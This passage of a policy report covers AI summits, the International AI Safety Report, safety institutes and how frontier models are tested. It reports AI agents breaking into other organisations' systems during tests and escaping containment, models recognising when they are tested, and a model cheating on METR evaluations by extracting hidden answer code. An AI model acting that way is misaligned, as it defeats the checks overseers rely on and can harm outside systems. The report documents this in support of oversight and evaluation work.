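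The accord is more specific about a company's internal organisation than the Paris Call, in which developers promise only to work on a clear structure with independent oversight. An outsider can ask a company who its auditor is and who sits on the committee. These terms also address known weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute criticises OpenAI for letting its leaders override its safety advisory group, and says it is unclear who at Google DeepMind, apart from its executives, could halt a release. A board committee would answer both criticisms if it could stop a release, but not if it only received reports. An auditor similarly needs access to unreleased models and the right to publish findings the company dislikes.

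The accord also includes Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, none of which appears on either list of Paris signatories. This may be because a company's home government can put more pressure on it than a foreign host can. A small summit could ask companies in other countries, such as Mistral and Cohere, to accept the same terms, which would probably be easier than persuading the American companies to sign a second text.

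### Do voluntary promises delay laws or prepare them?

The dispute over the Delhi declaration extends to company promises. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion that a company is taking significant action when it has changed nothing. Governments can use promises in the same way. In May 2024, Computer Weekly asked the British government when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the government replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves". The Future of Life Institute adds that the reassuring words of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI do not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation.

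Supporters see voluntary promises as a stopgap and a trial run. The companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. Voluntary promises can also survive a change of government. The companies' commitments remained in place after President Biden's executive order on AI was rescinded, though nobody in government monitored them.

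California's Senate Bill 53 is the best evidence that promises prepare the way for laws. At the Seoul summit, developers had promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks, but they faced no penalty for failing to do so. Under the law, which METR quotes, a large frontier developer "shall write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" such a framework, including how it assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework.

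The Seoul summit should get only part of the credit. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, eight months before the summit, and California's lawmakers could have copied the idea directly from the companies. But Seoul helped raise the number of companies publishing frameworks from three to twelve, which made it harder to argue that a legal duty to publish them was unreasonable.

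The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company whose framework says it "will" pause at a threshold may violate the law by carrying on. A violation is much harder to prove if the framework says only that the company "may consider" pausing, and Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Lawyers will probably advise companies to choose the weaker wording.

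The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly addresses this problem by specifying what a framework must contain. Companies that sign it must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. They must also give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Signing is one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

On this evidence, a promise is more likely to help a later law if it produces a document that lawmakers can require from every company. The Seoul commitments did this, and the shared repository planned in Paris could do the same if the signatories agree on a format for it. A promise to act responsibly gives lawmakers much less that they can write into law, and a minister can still cite it as a reason to delay legislation.

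## Creating an advisory body or a follow-up process

Few summit decisions have lasted as well as Bletchley's decision to commission a report on the state of AI science. Rishi Sunak announced at the end of that summit, in November 2023, that Yoshua Bengio would chair the report. Britain has since changed prime minister twice, and the United States has stopped backing the report, but Bengio's team still published a second full edition in February 2026.

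### The International AI Safety Report

Three months after the summit, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the rules for the report. These rules required an interim version of the first edition by the middle of 2024 and a full version by the end of the year.

| Step | Date | Time since Bletchley |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 1 February 2024 | 3 months |
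| Interim report | May 2024 | 6 months |
| First full report | 29 January 2025 | 15 months |
| Second full report | February 2026 | 27 months |

The first full report was about a month late but in time for the February 2025 Paris summit. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), 100 experts worked on it, including nominees of 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations.

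According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a team of more than 30 people wrote the second edition, and outside specialists commented on early drafts. A combined draft then went to a panel of government nominees, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from civil society and industry. The 18 industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, so the main developers had a chance to correct mistakes about their own models.

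The chair has the final say on the scope, the writers and the wording. A panel member who disagrees can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. Ireland's representative did this with the interim report, objecting that its tone was "excessively negative". No government can block a sentence, which is probably one reason the team has roughly kept to its deadlines.

The rules also bar the report from recommending policies. It can state that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes tests before release less reliable, but it cannot advise a minister to delay a release. This restriction makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support the same report, but someone else has to decide how to act on the findings.

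The 2026 edition lists fourteen people in its secretariat, nine at the British AI Security Institute and five at Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology awarded Mila the contract for this edition without a competition. If we assume that all fourteen work full time and cost £80,000 a year each, the secretariat would cost about £1.1 million a year. The department's *Response* (2024) reports that it spent £27.7 million on the two-day Bletchley summit, so a year of secretariat work would cost about 4 per cent as much, excluding the writers' and reviewers' time.

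Within three months of the summit, the report had an owner, a budget, a mandate and a date for its first publication. Most ideas from summits lack at least one of these.

### Whether the report changed any decisions

Politicians do use the report. On the day the second edition came out, a member of the House of Lords cited its finding that AI was improving faster than expected and asked whether it was time for the government to set up a commission (Westminster Brief). But this doesn't show that the report changed a decision.

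India is a more discouraging case, and shows that governments can welcome the evidence without acting on it. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition that highlighted testing, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and promises to act when a model reaches them. Later that month, his government hosted the Delhi summit, whose declaration treated AI security mainly as a subject for further study.

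Better proof would be a law or budget whose official explanation cites the report as the reason for changing an earlier plan. No clear case is known. The report may still have had influence, since officials who read it may make better decisions without citing it. But a host should not promise that an advisory body will change policy merely by publishing on time.

Such a body can keep working after a major country withdraws, as the American case shows. The United States is not on the 2026 list of countries that nominated panel members, but researchers at American universities still helped write the report and American companies still reviewed it. The withdrawal probably did little harm to the report's content, but the report has less authority with the government that matters most to the leading developers.

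### Why the IPCC is an imperfect model

The UN's climate panel inspired Sunak's panel, according to the Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. The UK government said the report's guiding principles drew on the climate panel's practice. Both bodies summarise research and leave policy to governments, but they reach their final wording differently.

Representatives of 195 governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line (Pouget, Dennis et al., *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, 2024). A government that has negotiated the wording will find it hard to dismiss the summary later. But a full assessment cycle takes five to seven years, and critics have accused the IPCC of understating climate impacts for the sake of political compromise.

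AI changes too fast for a reporting cycle as long as the IPCC's. Bengio and colleagues report that in early 2026 AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. If the length of these tasks tripled every year for six years, it would reach about nine working weeks. Nobody knows whether it will, but a report on the IPCC's schedule would risk describing models that companies had long since replaced.

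The IPCC relies mainly on peer-reviewed research, while much of the newest evidence on AI is held inside companies. The AI report uses only published sources, and Pouget and colleagues criticised the first edition's process for having no way to take in confidential data. They also noted that the British government had written the procedures alone and that most of the countries involved were rich.

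The paper concluded that one report could not be fast, independent and politically legitimate at once, so it recommended two. The UN would produce a broad report every few years, with governments closely involved, and independent scientists would write a narrower one on advanced AI every year. The scientists' report would need a permanent host, and the workshop behind the paper considered three options, each with a drawback: the network of safety institutes had an uncertain future, the OECD's membership was rather exclusive, and the International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, had weaker funding.

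The British government promised to provide the report's secretariat until a suitable international home was found. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said talks at the UN and among the safety institutes would inform the choice. A year later, the 2026 edition's secretariat was still in Britain and at Mila. The report therefore depends heavily on one government's willingness to keep paying for it.

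### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created its own 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, after governments agreed to the idea in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. The panel presents its findings to governments at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first took place in Geneva in July 2026 (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). That was 22 months after the compact, whereas Bengio's team produced its interim report in six months.

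The UN process takes longer, but it is open to all member states, so no host has to defend a guest list. The UN panel also covers more subjects than the International AI Safety Report, though it excludes military uses. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report's 2026 edition to risks from the most capable systems, partly to complement the UN's work, and left out subjects such as bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact.

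The panel's preliminary report makes no policy recommendations either. Mila says the panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, wanted to keep the report strictly evidence-based and avoid politicising the work. Two years earlier, Pouget and colleagues had warned against this kind of purely scientific process at the UN, fearing it would dilute the material on risk without gaining the political support that comes from involving governments in the writing.

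The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise in which scientists would write the annual report and a separate advisory council could review it and add footnotes. Working groups would publish twice a year, and more often on urgent subjects.

Because Bengio leads both reports, the two teams can easily avoid duplicating work, but a government that distrusts one report may not accept the other as an independent check.

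### How the safety institutes began

Britain and the United States had laid groundwork for the first AI safety institutes before the Bletchley summit, which often gets credit for them. Britain already had a government taskforce on advanced AI, with £100 million in funding, and announced a week before the summit that it would set up an institute. Computer Weekly's *AI Summit* reports that the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced the American institute at Bletchley. Two days earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order that gave much of the testing work to NIST, the standards agency that would house the institute.

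Both governments would therefore probably have set up some kind of testing body anyway. The summit gave them a reason to announce the bodies that week, and perhaps to give them similar names and tasks. Raimondo also promised a formal partnership between the two bodies, which might have taken longer without the summit.

The summits contributed more to the network between the institutes. At Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU declared that they would cooperate on the science of AI safety, and the institutes held their first network meeting in San Francisco that November. By January 2025, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, the network linked bodies from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, as well as the EU's AI Office. China was not a member. Without the Seoul summit, a few pairs of institutes might still have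 worked together, but a group of ten seems less likely to have formed.

The British and American institutes and the international network then dropped the word "safety" from their names. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* reports that Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and that it would no longer consider bias and freedom of expression. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the network took the name NAAIMES, which refers to measurement, evaluation and science.

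An institution can survive a change of government by taking a new name. An American official who dislikes talk of AI safety may still want to know whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and the same testers can find out. But each change of mandate can also drop work that people wanted the original body to do. A host who proposes an institute should therefore write down which tests it must continue under any name.

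The British institute now has a kind of influence that is hard to trace to the scientific report. In November 2026 it warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". He asked the institute to publish the letter and cited it before a parliamentary committee, where he also announced a new cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. The attack on a government department the week before may have mattered as much as the letter. Still, an adviser inside government can reach a prime minister within days, while an international report usually has to wait for its next edition.

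### New bodies that people proposed in 2026

At the G7 summit in Évian in June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an "international forum". In the speech KSAT quotes, he wanted it to set testing standards accepted worldwide, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and give countries somewhere to cooperate. Aidan Gomez of Cohere said afterwards that participants had discussed several proposals and that the consensus was "we need something".

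On 13 October, scientists published a more specific open letter. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* counts 463 signatories from 34 countries, among them Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They want developers to use computers with no outside connection, at least at first, for models capable of cyberattacks. A new international body would work out safer ways to give such models internet access. Developers would have to tell this body about any escape from containment, and it would keep a register of escapes and eventually publish it.

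People who cited a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" in Paris a month later may have meant this letter. The subject and timing fit, but news reports on the letter do not use that title, so it is safer not to assume the two are the same.

The letter followed several cases in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, including those of Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share models. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. Infostart reports that he saw the incidents mainly as engineering mistakes, not as signs of an existential risk. The signatories partly agree, since *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes the letter as calling some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". A register of failures would be useful on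 either view, just as airlines report near misses whether the cause was a bad design or a careless mechanic.

The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, made a different objection a few days before the letter came out. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), she considered the EU's AI Act sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. The act may be sufficient inside the EU, but it gives governments outside it no right to be told about an accident.

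A planner can test such proposals by asking who already does the work.

| Task | Proposed by | Who already does some of it |
|---|---|---|
| Common testing standards | Altman | NAAIMES |
| Impartial analysis of risks | Altman | Bengio's report, the UN panel |
| A place for governments to meet | Altman | The AI summits, the G20, the Global Dialogue |
| Rules for containing dangerous models | The October letter | Mostly the companies themselves |
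| A register of containment failures | The October letter | Nobody yet, though the Paris signatories plan a warning channel |

Existing bodies cover most of Altman's list, so giving them more money and members might achieve as much as creating a new forum. The register would fill a clearer gap, but it would need a government or an organisation to run it and a way to make companies report. A small summit could start with a voluntary version. For example, five developers could promise to report each containment failure to the British institute within 72 hours, and Britain could promise to pay for staff for two years.

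### What the Nuclear Security Summits achieved by repetition

A host can also plan several meetings from the start and use each one as a deadline. President Obama did this with the Nuclear Security Summits, which aimed to keep nuclear weapons material away from terrorists. Leaders met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014, and Washington again in 2016. The first meeting brought together 47 countries, more than Bletchley.

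The leaders agreed on a joint text at each Nuclear Security Summit, but much of the practical work came from countries' own promises about what they would do at home. Each government then had to face the others two years later. In 2010, Ukraine promised to give up all its highly enriched uranium by the next summit. The last shipment left the country in March 2012, days before the leaders met in Seoul.

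From 2012, groups of countries also brought joint promises, which diplomats called "gift baskets". A few governments wrote a text on one subject, such as guarding radioactive sources or preventing smuggling, and others could sign it. In 2014, 35 countries promised to build the International Atomic Energy Agency's guidelines into their national rules. Russia did not join, but the others didn't need its consent, so it could not weaken the text.

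Obama told the last Nuclear Security Summit that, by one count, countries had made some 260 specific commitments and carried out three-quarters of them. Those figures came from the host, and some governments probably promised things they had already planned. The summits also encouraged countries to ratify a 2005 amendment to the treaty on protecting nuclear material. The amendment came into force in May 2016, a month after the last summit.

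Russia stayed away from that meeting, and Obama left office the following January. The organisers had prepared for the end of the summits by giving unfinished work to the UN, the International Atomic Energy Agency, Interpol and two other bodies, and by setting up a contact group of officials. But presidents and prime ministers no longer had to report to one another. In 2020 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that rates countries' nuclear security, found that progress had slowed significantly. The end of the summits may not be the only reason, since countries may have made the easiest promises first.

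An AI summit could copy the gift basket quite easily. For example, six countries could agree to name an incident office by a certain date, and the host could invite others to join at the next meeting. For this to work, the host should announce that meeting before the first one ends.

### The AI summit series

On the first day of the Bletchley summit, the British government announced that South Korea would host a summit in six months and France one in a year. The companies at the Seoul summit could therefore use the Paris summit as the deadline for their safety frameworks.

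The summits soon covered more than safety, and their names changed from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Seoul Summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. France, for example, added culture and the future of work. Because each host chose its own subjects, a government that had made a promise on model testing at one summit could attend the next without anyone asking about it.

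*The Future of the AI Summit Series* proposed several remedies in January 2025. A core group of about sixteen members, including the United States, China and the EU, would work on advanced AI while the host ran a broader programme. Countries in the core group would bid two years ahead to host a summit, and three successive hosts would plan together. Technical and ministerial meetings between summits would check on earlier promises. A small permanent staff would support every summit, and each host would add its own people.

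The memo did not recommend a full secretariat yet. Hosts put more effort into a summit they can shape, and heads of government may lose interest in one that officials run by fixed rules. An existing organisation could supply the staff. The OECD, for instance, has the experience, but China is not a member.

The core group would decide its own members and who may host, so it would face the usual complaints about closed meetings. The memo suggests criteria such as AI capability, expertise and existing regulation, and a periodic review, but those criteria would still favour countries that are already ahead.

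The Oxford group reviewed progress in its July 2026 follow-up to *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. Hosts had been announced as far ahead as 2028, close to the two years' notice the memo had recommended. But hosts still set the agenda, and the secretariat was still improvised. The group again called for a more durable staff, a core group and technical meetings. Hosts seem willing to accept a calendar, which commits them to little, but less willing to give up control of the agenda or pay for staff who will serve another host's summit.

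### Britain's plan for Manchester

Britain has another chance to build something that lasts. Burnham announced in September 2026 that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency, and Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas* quotes him as seeking a single set of global principles and standards. By the end of November he had named the planned result the Manchester Compact. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates the summit to 27 and 28 November 2027.

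10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims. People should be able to see when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should benefit the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. These are still principles, but the second and third could become commitments with named parties and deadlines.

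Burnham is already responsible for the plan as chair of the cabinet committee, and the AI Security Institute is working on the technical side. The institute is due to publish the plan's first product, a set of proposed international standards, before the G20 meeting in Miami in December, almost a year ahead of the Manchester summit. Other governments will therefore have a draft to debate early on, and Burnham will soon learn which governments object and to which proposals.

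Burnham has less control over the mandate. The G20 includes the United States, whose delegation in Delhi rejected global governance of AI, and China, which may not want foreign experts to inspect its developers. A text that both accept might include only a weak form of the third aim. Burnham could avoid this by following the nuclear model, with a short compact for everyone and gift baskets for those willing to do more. For example, Britain, Canada, France and Japan could agree on independent testing without waiting for the other members.

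The timetable is another problem. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until November 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He could ask ministers to agree on incident reporting by the spring and leave only the harder questions for the leaders.

The G20 has no permanent secretariat, so British officials will lose their authority over the process soon after the summit. To last beyond that, the compact needs a clause such as "NAAIMES will publish its first review of these commitments by 30 June 2028, and Britain will pay for the staff until the end of 2029." NAAIMES would have to agree first, and China would probably want a say in a review by a network it does not belong to. South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, takes over the G20 presidency in 2028, so Burnham could ask it now to put the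 review on its agenda.

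## Settling technical standards

Suppose Burnham wants the Manchester Compact to include the sentence "Models above a dangerous threshold will not be released." The leaders could accept it within a day, since none of them wants dangerous models on the market. But because the sentence doesn't define the threshold, a company would not know whether it could release a new model.

### What the sentence leaves open

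Negotiators would have to make at least seven choices before anyone could apply the rule.

| Choice | What they would have to decide |
|---|---|
| Capability | Breaking into networks, helping to build a weapon, or something else? |
| Tasks | An undefended network, or one whose staff respond to an attack? |
| Effort | How much computing power and expert help may testers use? |
| Safeguards | The product that customers get, or a version that refuses nothing? |
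| Runs | One attempt at each task, ten or a hundred? |
| Success | The whole task, or most of its steps? Does cheating count? |
| Tester | The company, a government institute or a private firm? |

If each choice had only two possible answers, there would be 128 versions of the rule, and the same model could pass some and fail others.

The right answers depend on which threats worry the leaders. If they worry about ordinary criminals, testers should examine the product customers can buy, with its safeguards on. If they worry about a foreign intelligence service stealing the model, testers should switch the safeguards off, because a thief could probably remove them.

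Effort is the least familiar item in the table. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the tester gave it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. Capability elicitation is the work of finding out what a model can do at its best. Another week of this work might always raise the score, so a rule has to specify how much is enough.

Even "model" and "released" need definitions. Developers often keep training a model after testers first see it, and they may use it inside the company long before they sell it.

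### Ten runs of a network attack

The British AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated corporate network in which a full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 runs. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had finished it in 6 of 10 runs.

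Suppose the rule barred the release of any model that finishes this attack more than half the time. Ten runs are too few to tell whether either version passes, although the older one seems to pass and the newer one to fail. The exact 95 per cent interval, roughly the range of true success rates that fit the result, is 7 to 65 per cent for the older version and 26 to 88 per cent for the newer one. Both ranges include 50 per cent. Even 60 successes in 100 runs would give a range from just under 50 to 70 per cent.

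The results don't firmly establish that the newer version is better at this attack either. If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 37 per cent of comparisons. A real improvement is still likely, because in 3 of 10 attempts the newer version also completed a second simulated network that no model had completed before.

More runs would narrow the ranges at a reasonable cost. AISI let each run use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Assuming a price of $10 per million tokens, 100 runs would cost at most $100,000, a small sum for a frontier developer.

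The other choices are harder to settle with money. In its ten runs, the older version completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, or 69 per cent. It therefore exceeds a 50 per cent limit if the rule counts steps, but not if it counts finished attacks. A real attacker can also try again. If each attempt independently has a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 83 per cent.

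Performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, so the true success rate also depends on how much an attacker is willing to spend. On the other hand, the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. A company could quote AISI to argue that the test exaggerates the danger, and a critic could quote AISI to argue that the test understates it.

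AISI also runs a set of shorter hacking tasks, limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate how long a task they can handle. The limit lets AISI compare models over time, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what they can do. A test that is good for tracking progress may therefore be a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model.

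Any limit would also need a date for revision. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow almost threefold at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one.

### How to score a model that cheats

METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

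| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| It discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | outside the range METR's tasks measure reliably |

If the limit were 40 hours, or one working week, the model would be under it by the usual method and over it by the other two.

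Counting a cheating attempt as a failure seems right for a test of programming, because a model that finds the answer key has not shown that it can write the software. But if the rule is about hacking, breaking into the answer key may be exactly the ability that worries people. Discarding the attempts avoids the question, but here it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the tester may be partly responsible for the result.

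METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend. Experts can thus reach a decision when a measurement fails. A rule could allow for that, but its drafters would have to specify whose judgement counts.

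A standard that relies on outside testers should give them the right to publish unwelcome results. METR did its evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about it. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

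### When institutes test the same model

For several governments to enforce one limit, their institutes need to get the same result from the same model. The network now called NAAIMES has published three joint exercises relevant to this.

The first joint test took place in October and November 2024, before the network's first meeting. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights anyone could download. They chose easy public tests because they wanted to study the process more than the model. The experts met every week.

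The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model on school mathematics problems, after showing it eight worked examples, and got scores of 96.4, 94.8 and 89.9 per cent. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the experts shared their code and records and traced the differences to limits on answer length and to the way the software read the answers. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent.

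Debugging could not remove the differences in reading comprehension scores, because the institutes had deliberately given the model different instructions. The American institute had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions, and the model scored 82.7. It scored 73.3 with the British institute's basic instructions and 77.5 with the Singaporean institute's. If the limit had been 80, the model would have exceeded it in the American test but not in the other two, even though none of the institutes had made a mistake.

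The second exercise, in 2025, tested whether safeguards work in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, which covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Most of the results came from a single run, and for most languages only a few people checked the answers.

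Later that year, the network tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. One part of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of private information in nine languages. Two other AI models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people checked the verdicts. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI judges disagreed with people in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the judge and the language, usually because the judges were too lenient. In one task, the judges considered it harmless to ask an agent to move money from stolen accounts.

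Errors on this scale could decide whether a model passes. People judged the safer of the two agents to have behaved acceptably in about 46 per cent of cases. If an AI judge disagreed with them in 25 per cent of cases and was too lenient every time, the agent's score would rise to about 71 per cent. Replacing the AI judges with people would help, but people also need rules for borderline cases. For example, Seah and colleagues ask whether an agent that sends a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name has done anything wrong.

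In the other part of the exercise, the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office gave two models 119 hacking tasks, usually with ten attempts at each. On about half of the tasks in the larger set, each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so a single attempt could easily mislead. Some failures were the testers' fault. In one task, the instructions misnamed a file, which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. In the larger set, 13 per cent of one model's failures and 40 per cent of the other's showed signs of problems with the test environment.

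Testing advice can also go out of date quickly. In the exercise, doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens brought almost no extra successes, though Seah and colleagues warned that more capable models might differ. Less than a year later, Mythos Preview's performance on AISI's simulated network was still improving at 100 million tokens. If a standard had fixed the budget at 2.5 million in 2025, testers following it would have badly underestimated the model's abilities.

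Taking part in a joint test does not necessarily enable a country to run one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published records of three joint exercises and finds that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but neither Kenya nor Canada has a documented run in any of the three. They may have preferred other work, and the records may be incomplete. But a government that cannot run a test has to trust another government's result when it decides whether to allow a model. The paper recommends that each participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the exercise.

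The network completed its first guidance on best practice around a meeting in Seoul in the summer of 2026, about 20 months after it first met. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose tests, make results comparable, draw out a model's abilities and keep records. It advises testers and does not set limits on what a model may do. The members plan to work on agents next, the area where the joint exercises found the most problems.

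### How long detailed rules take

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is probably the closest thing to a detailed international rulebook for frontier models. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening online meeting on 30 September 2024. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Bengio, led four working groups and published three drafts for comment. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline, and Meta refused to sign it.

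Even this code does not give the number missing from the Manchester sentence, because it lets each company define its own levels of risk. That may have been the right choice, since a fixed score would soon have gone out of date. But leaders are unlikely to settle in a day a question that so many specialists left open after nine months.

Formal standards take longer. In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards for the AI Act by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in October 2025 they were still changing their procedures to speed up the work. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) says its standards usually take about three years from proposal to publication. Two-thirds of the participating national bodies must approve the text, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. ISO's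 best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001 from December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems but sets no limit on what a model may be able to do.

Some of this delay is useful, because each round of comments gives people who run tests a chance to find a mistake like the wrong file name. But some of it comes from relying on experts who have other jobs and meet only occasionally. The EU code was much faster than a typical ISO standard, probably because a small group drafted it and the law set a deadline. Even if a summit can't write a technical standard itself, it can provide a small drafting group and a deadline.

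### What Asilomar settled in under four days

Scientists agreed on technical safety rules at a short meeting in February 1975. About 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, where AI researchers wrote their 23 principles in 2017. The 1975 meeting was about recombinant DNA, then a new technique for joining genes from different organisms and copying them inside bacteria. Some scientists feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer.

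In under four days, the participants agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk, in four grades from minimal to high. The lowest grade required little more than lab coats and a rule against sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth. The highest required airlocks, low air pressure in the laboratory and showers. For riskier work, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The participants decided that nobody should yet do certain experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes. On the last morning, only a few people opposed the organisers' statement.

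Much of the work had taken place beforehand. In July 1974, a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg had published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows they did. The participants wanted to resume their research, so they had a strong reason to agree. Three working groups had also prepared papers on different kinds of experiment.

The subject was narrow, too, and many of the people who used the technique could fit in one hall. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, could make the rules a condition of its grants. Its advisory committee on the subject met the day after the conference ended.

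It also helped that the biologists' rules depended on things a laboratory manager could see, such as where the DNA came from, which bacterium carried it and how the room was built, so nobody had to measure how dangerous the new organism was. When in doubt, the participants chose the stricter grade, and NIH relaxed the rules a few years later when no evidence of harm had appeared.

The four days at Asilomar produced an outline, which NIH turned into detailed guidelines by June 1976, 16 months after the conference and 23 months after Berg's letter. A suitable weakened bacterium was also not ready until 1976. Like a summit with good sherpas, Asilomar was fast because the meeting was a short part of a process that took almost two years.

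The organisers also narrowed the agenda by leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of changing human genes. Few members of the public took part. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended some of the experiments at Harvard and MIT while a citizens' panel examined the risks. NIH's guidelines did not bind companies that received no NIH funding.

| Condition in 1975 | Does AI meet it in 2026? |
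|---|---|
| Scientists had paused the riskiest work | No. Leading companies support a pause only if rivals stop too |
| Experts had written papers for the meeting | Partly. Bengio's report and the NAAIMES guidance could serve |
| The technique was narrow | No. One model can write software, give medical advice and attack a network |
| Most of the key people could fit into a hall | Mostly, for training frontier models. Users of open-weight models are far too many |
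| A funder could impose the rules | No. Private investors pay for most of the work, so governments would need laws or contracts |
| The rules depended on visible features | Partly. Computing power is visible, but dangerous abilities are not |

As the last row suggests, leaders could quickly agree on a threshold for training computation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's law on frontier models uses 10²⁶. A developer can work out in advance whether a model will exceed such a threshold. But training computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A later model may be as capable with less training, and Mythos Preview got further in AISI's simulated attack simply by using more tokens. A threshold is therefore much more useful for deciding which models to test than for deciding which to release.

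### Agreeing on what to research

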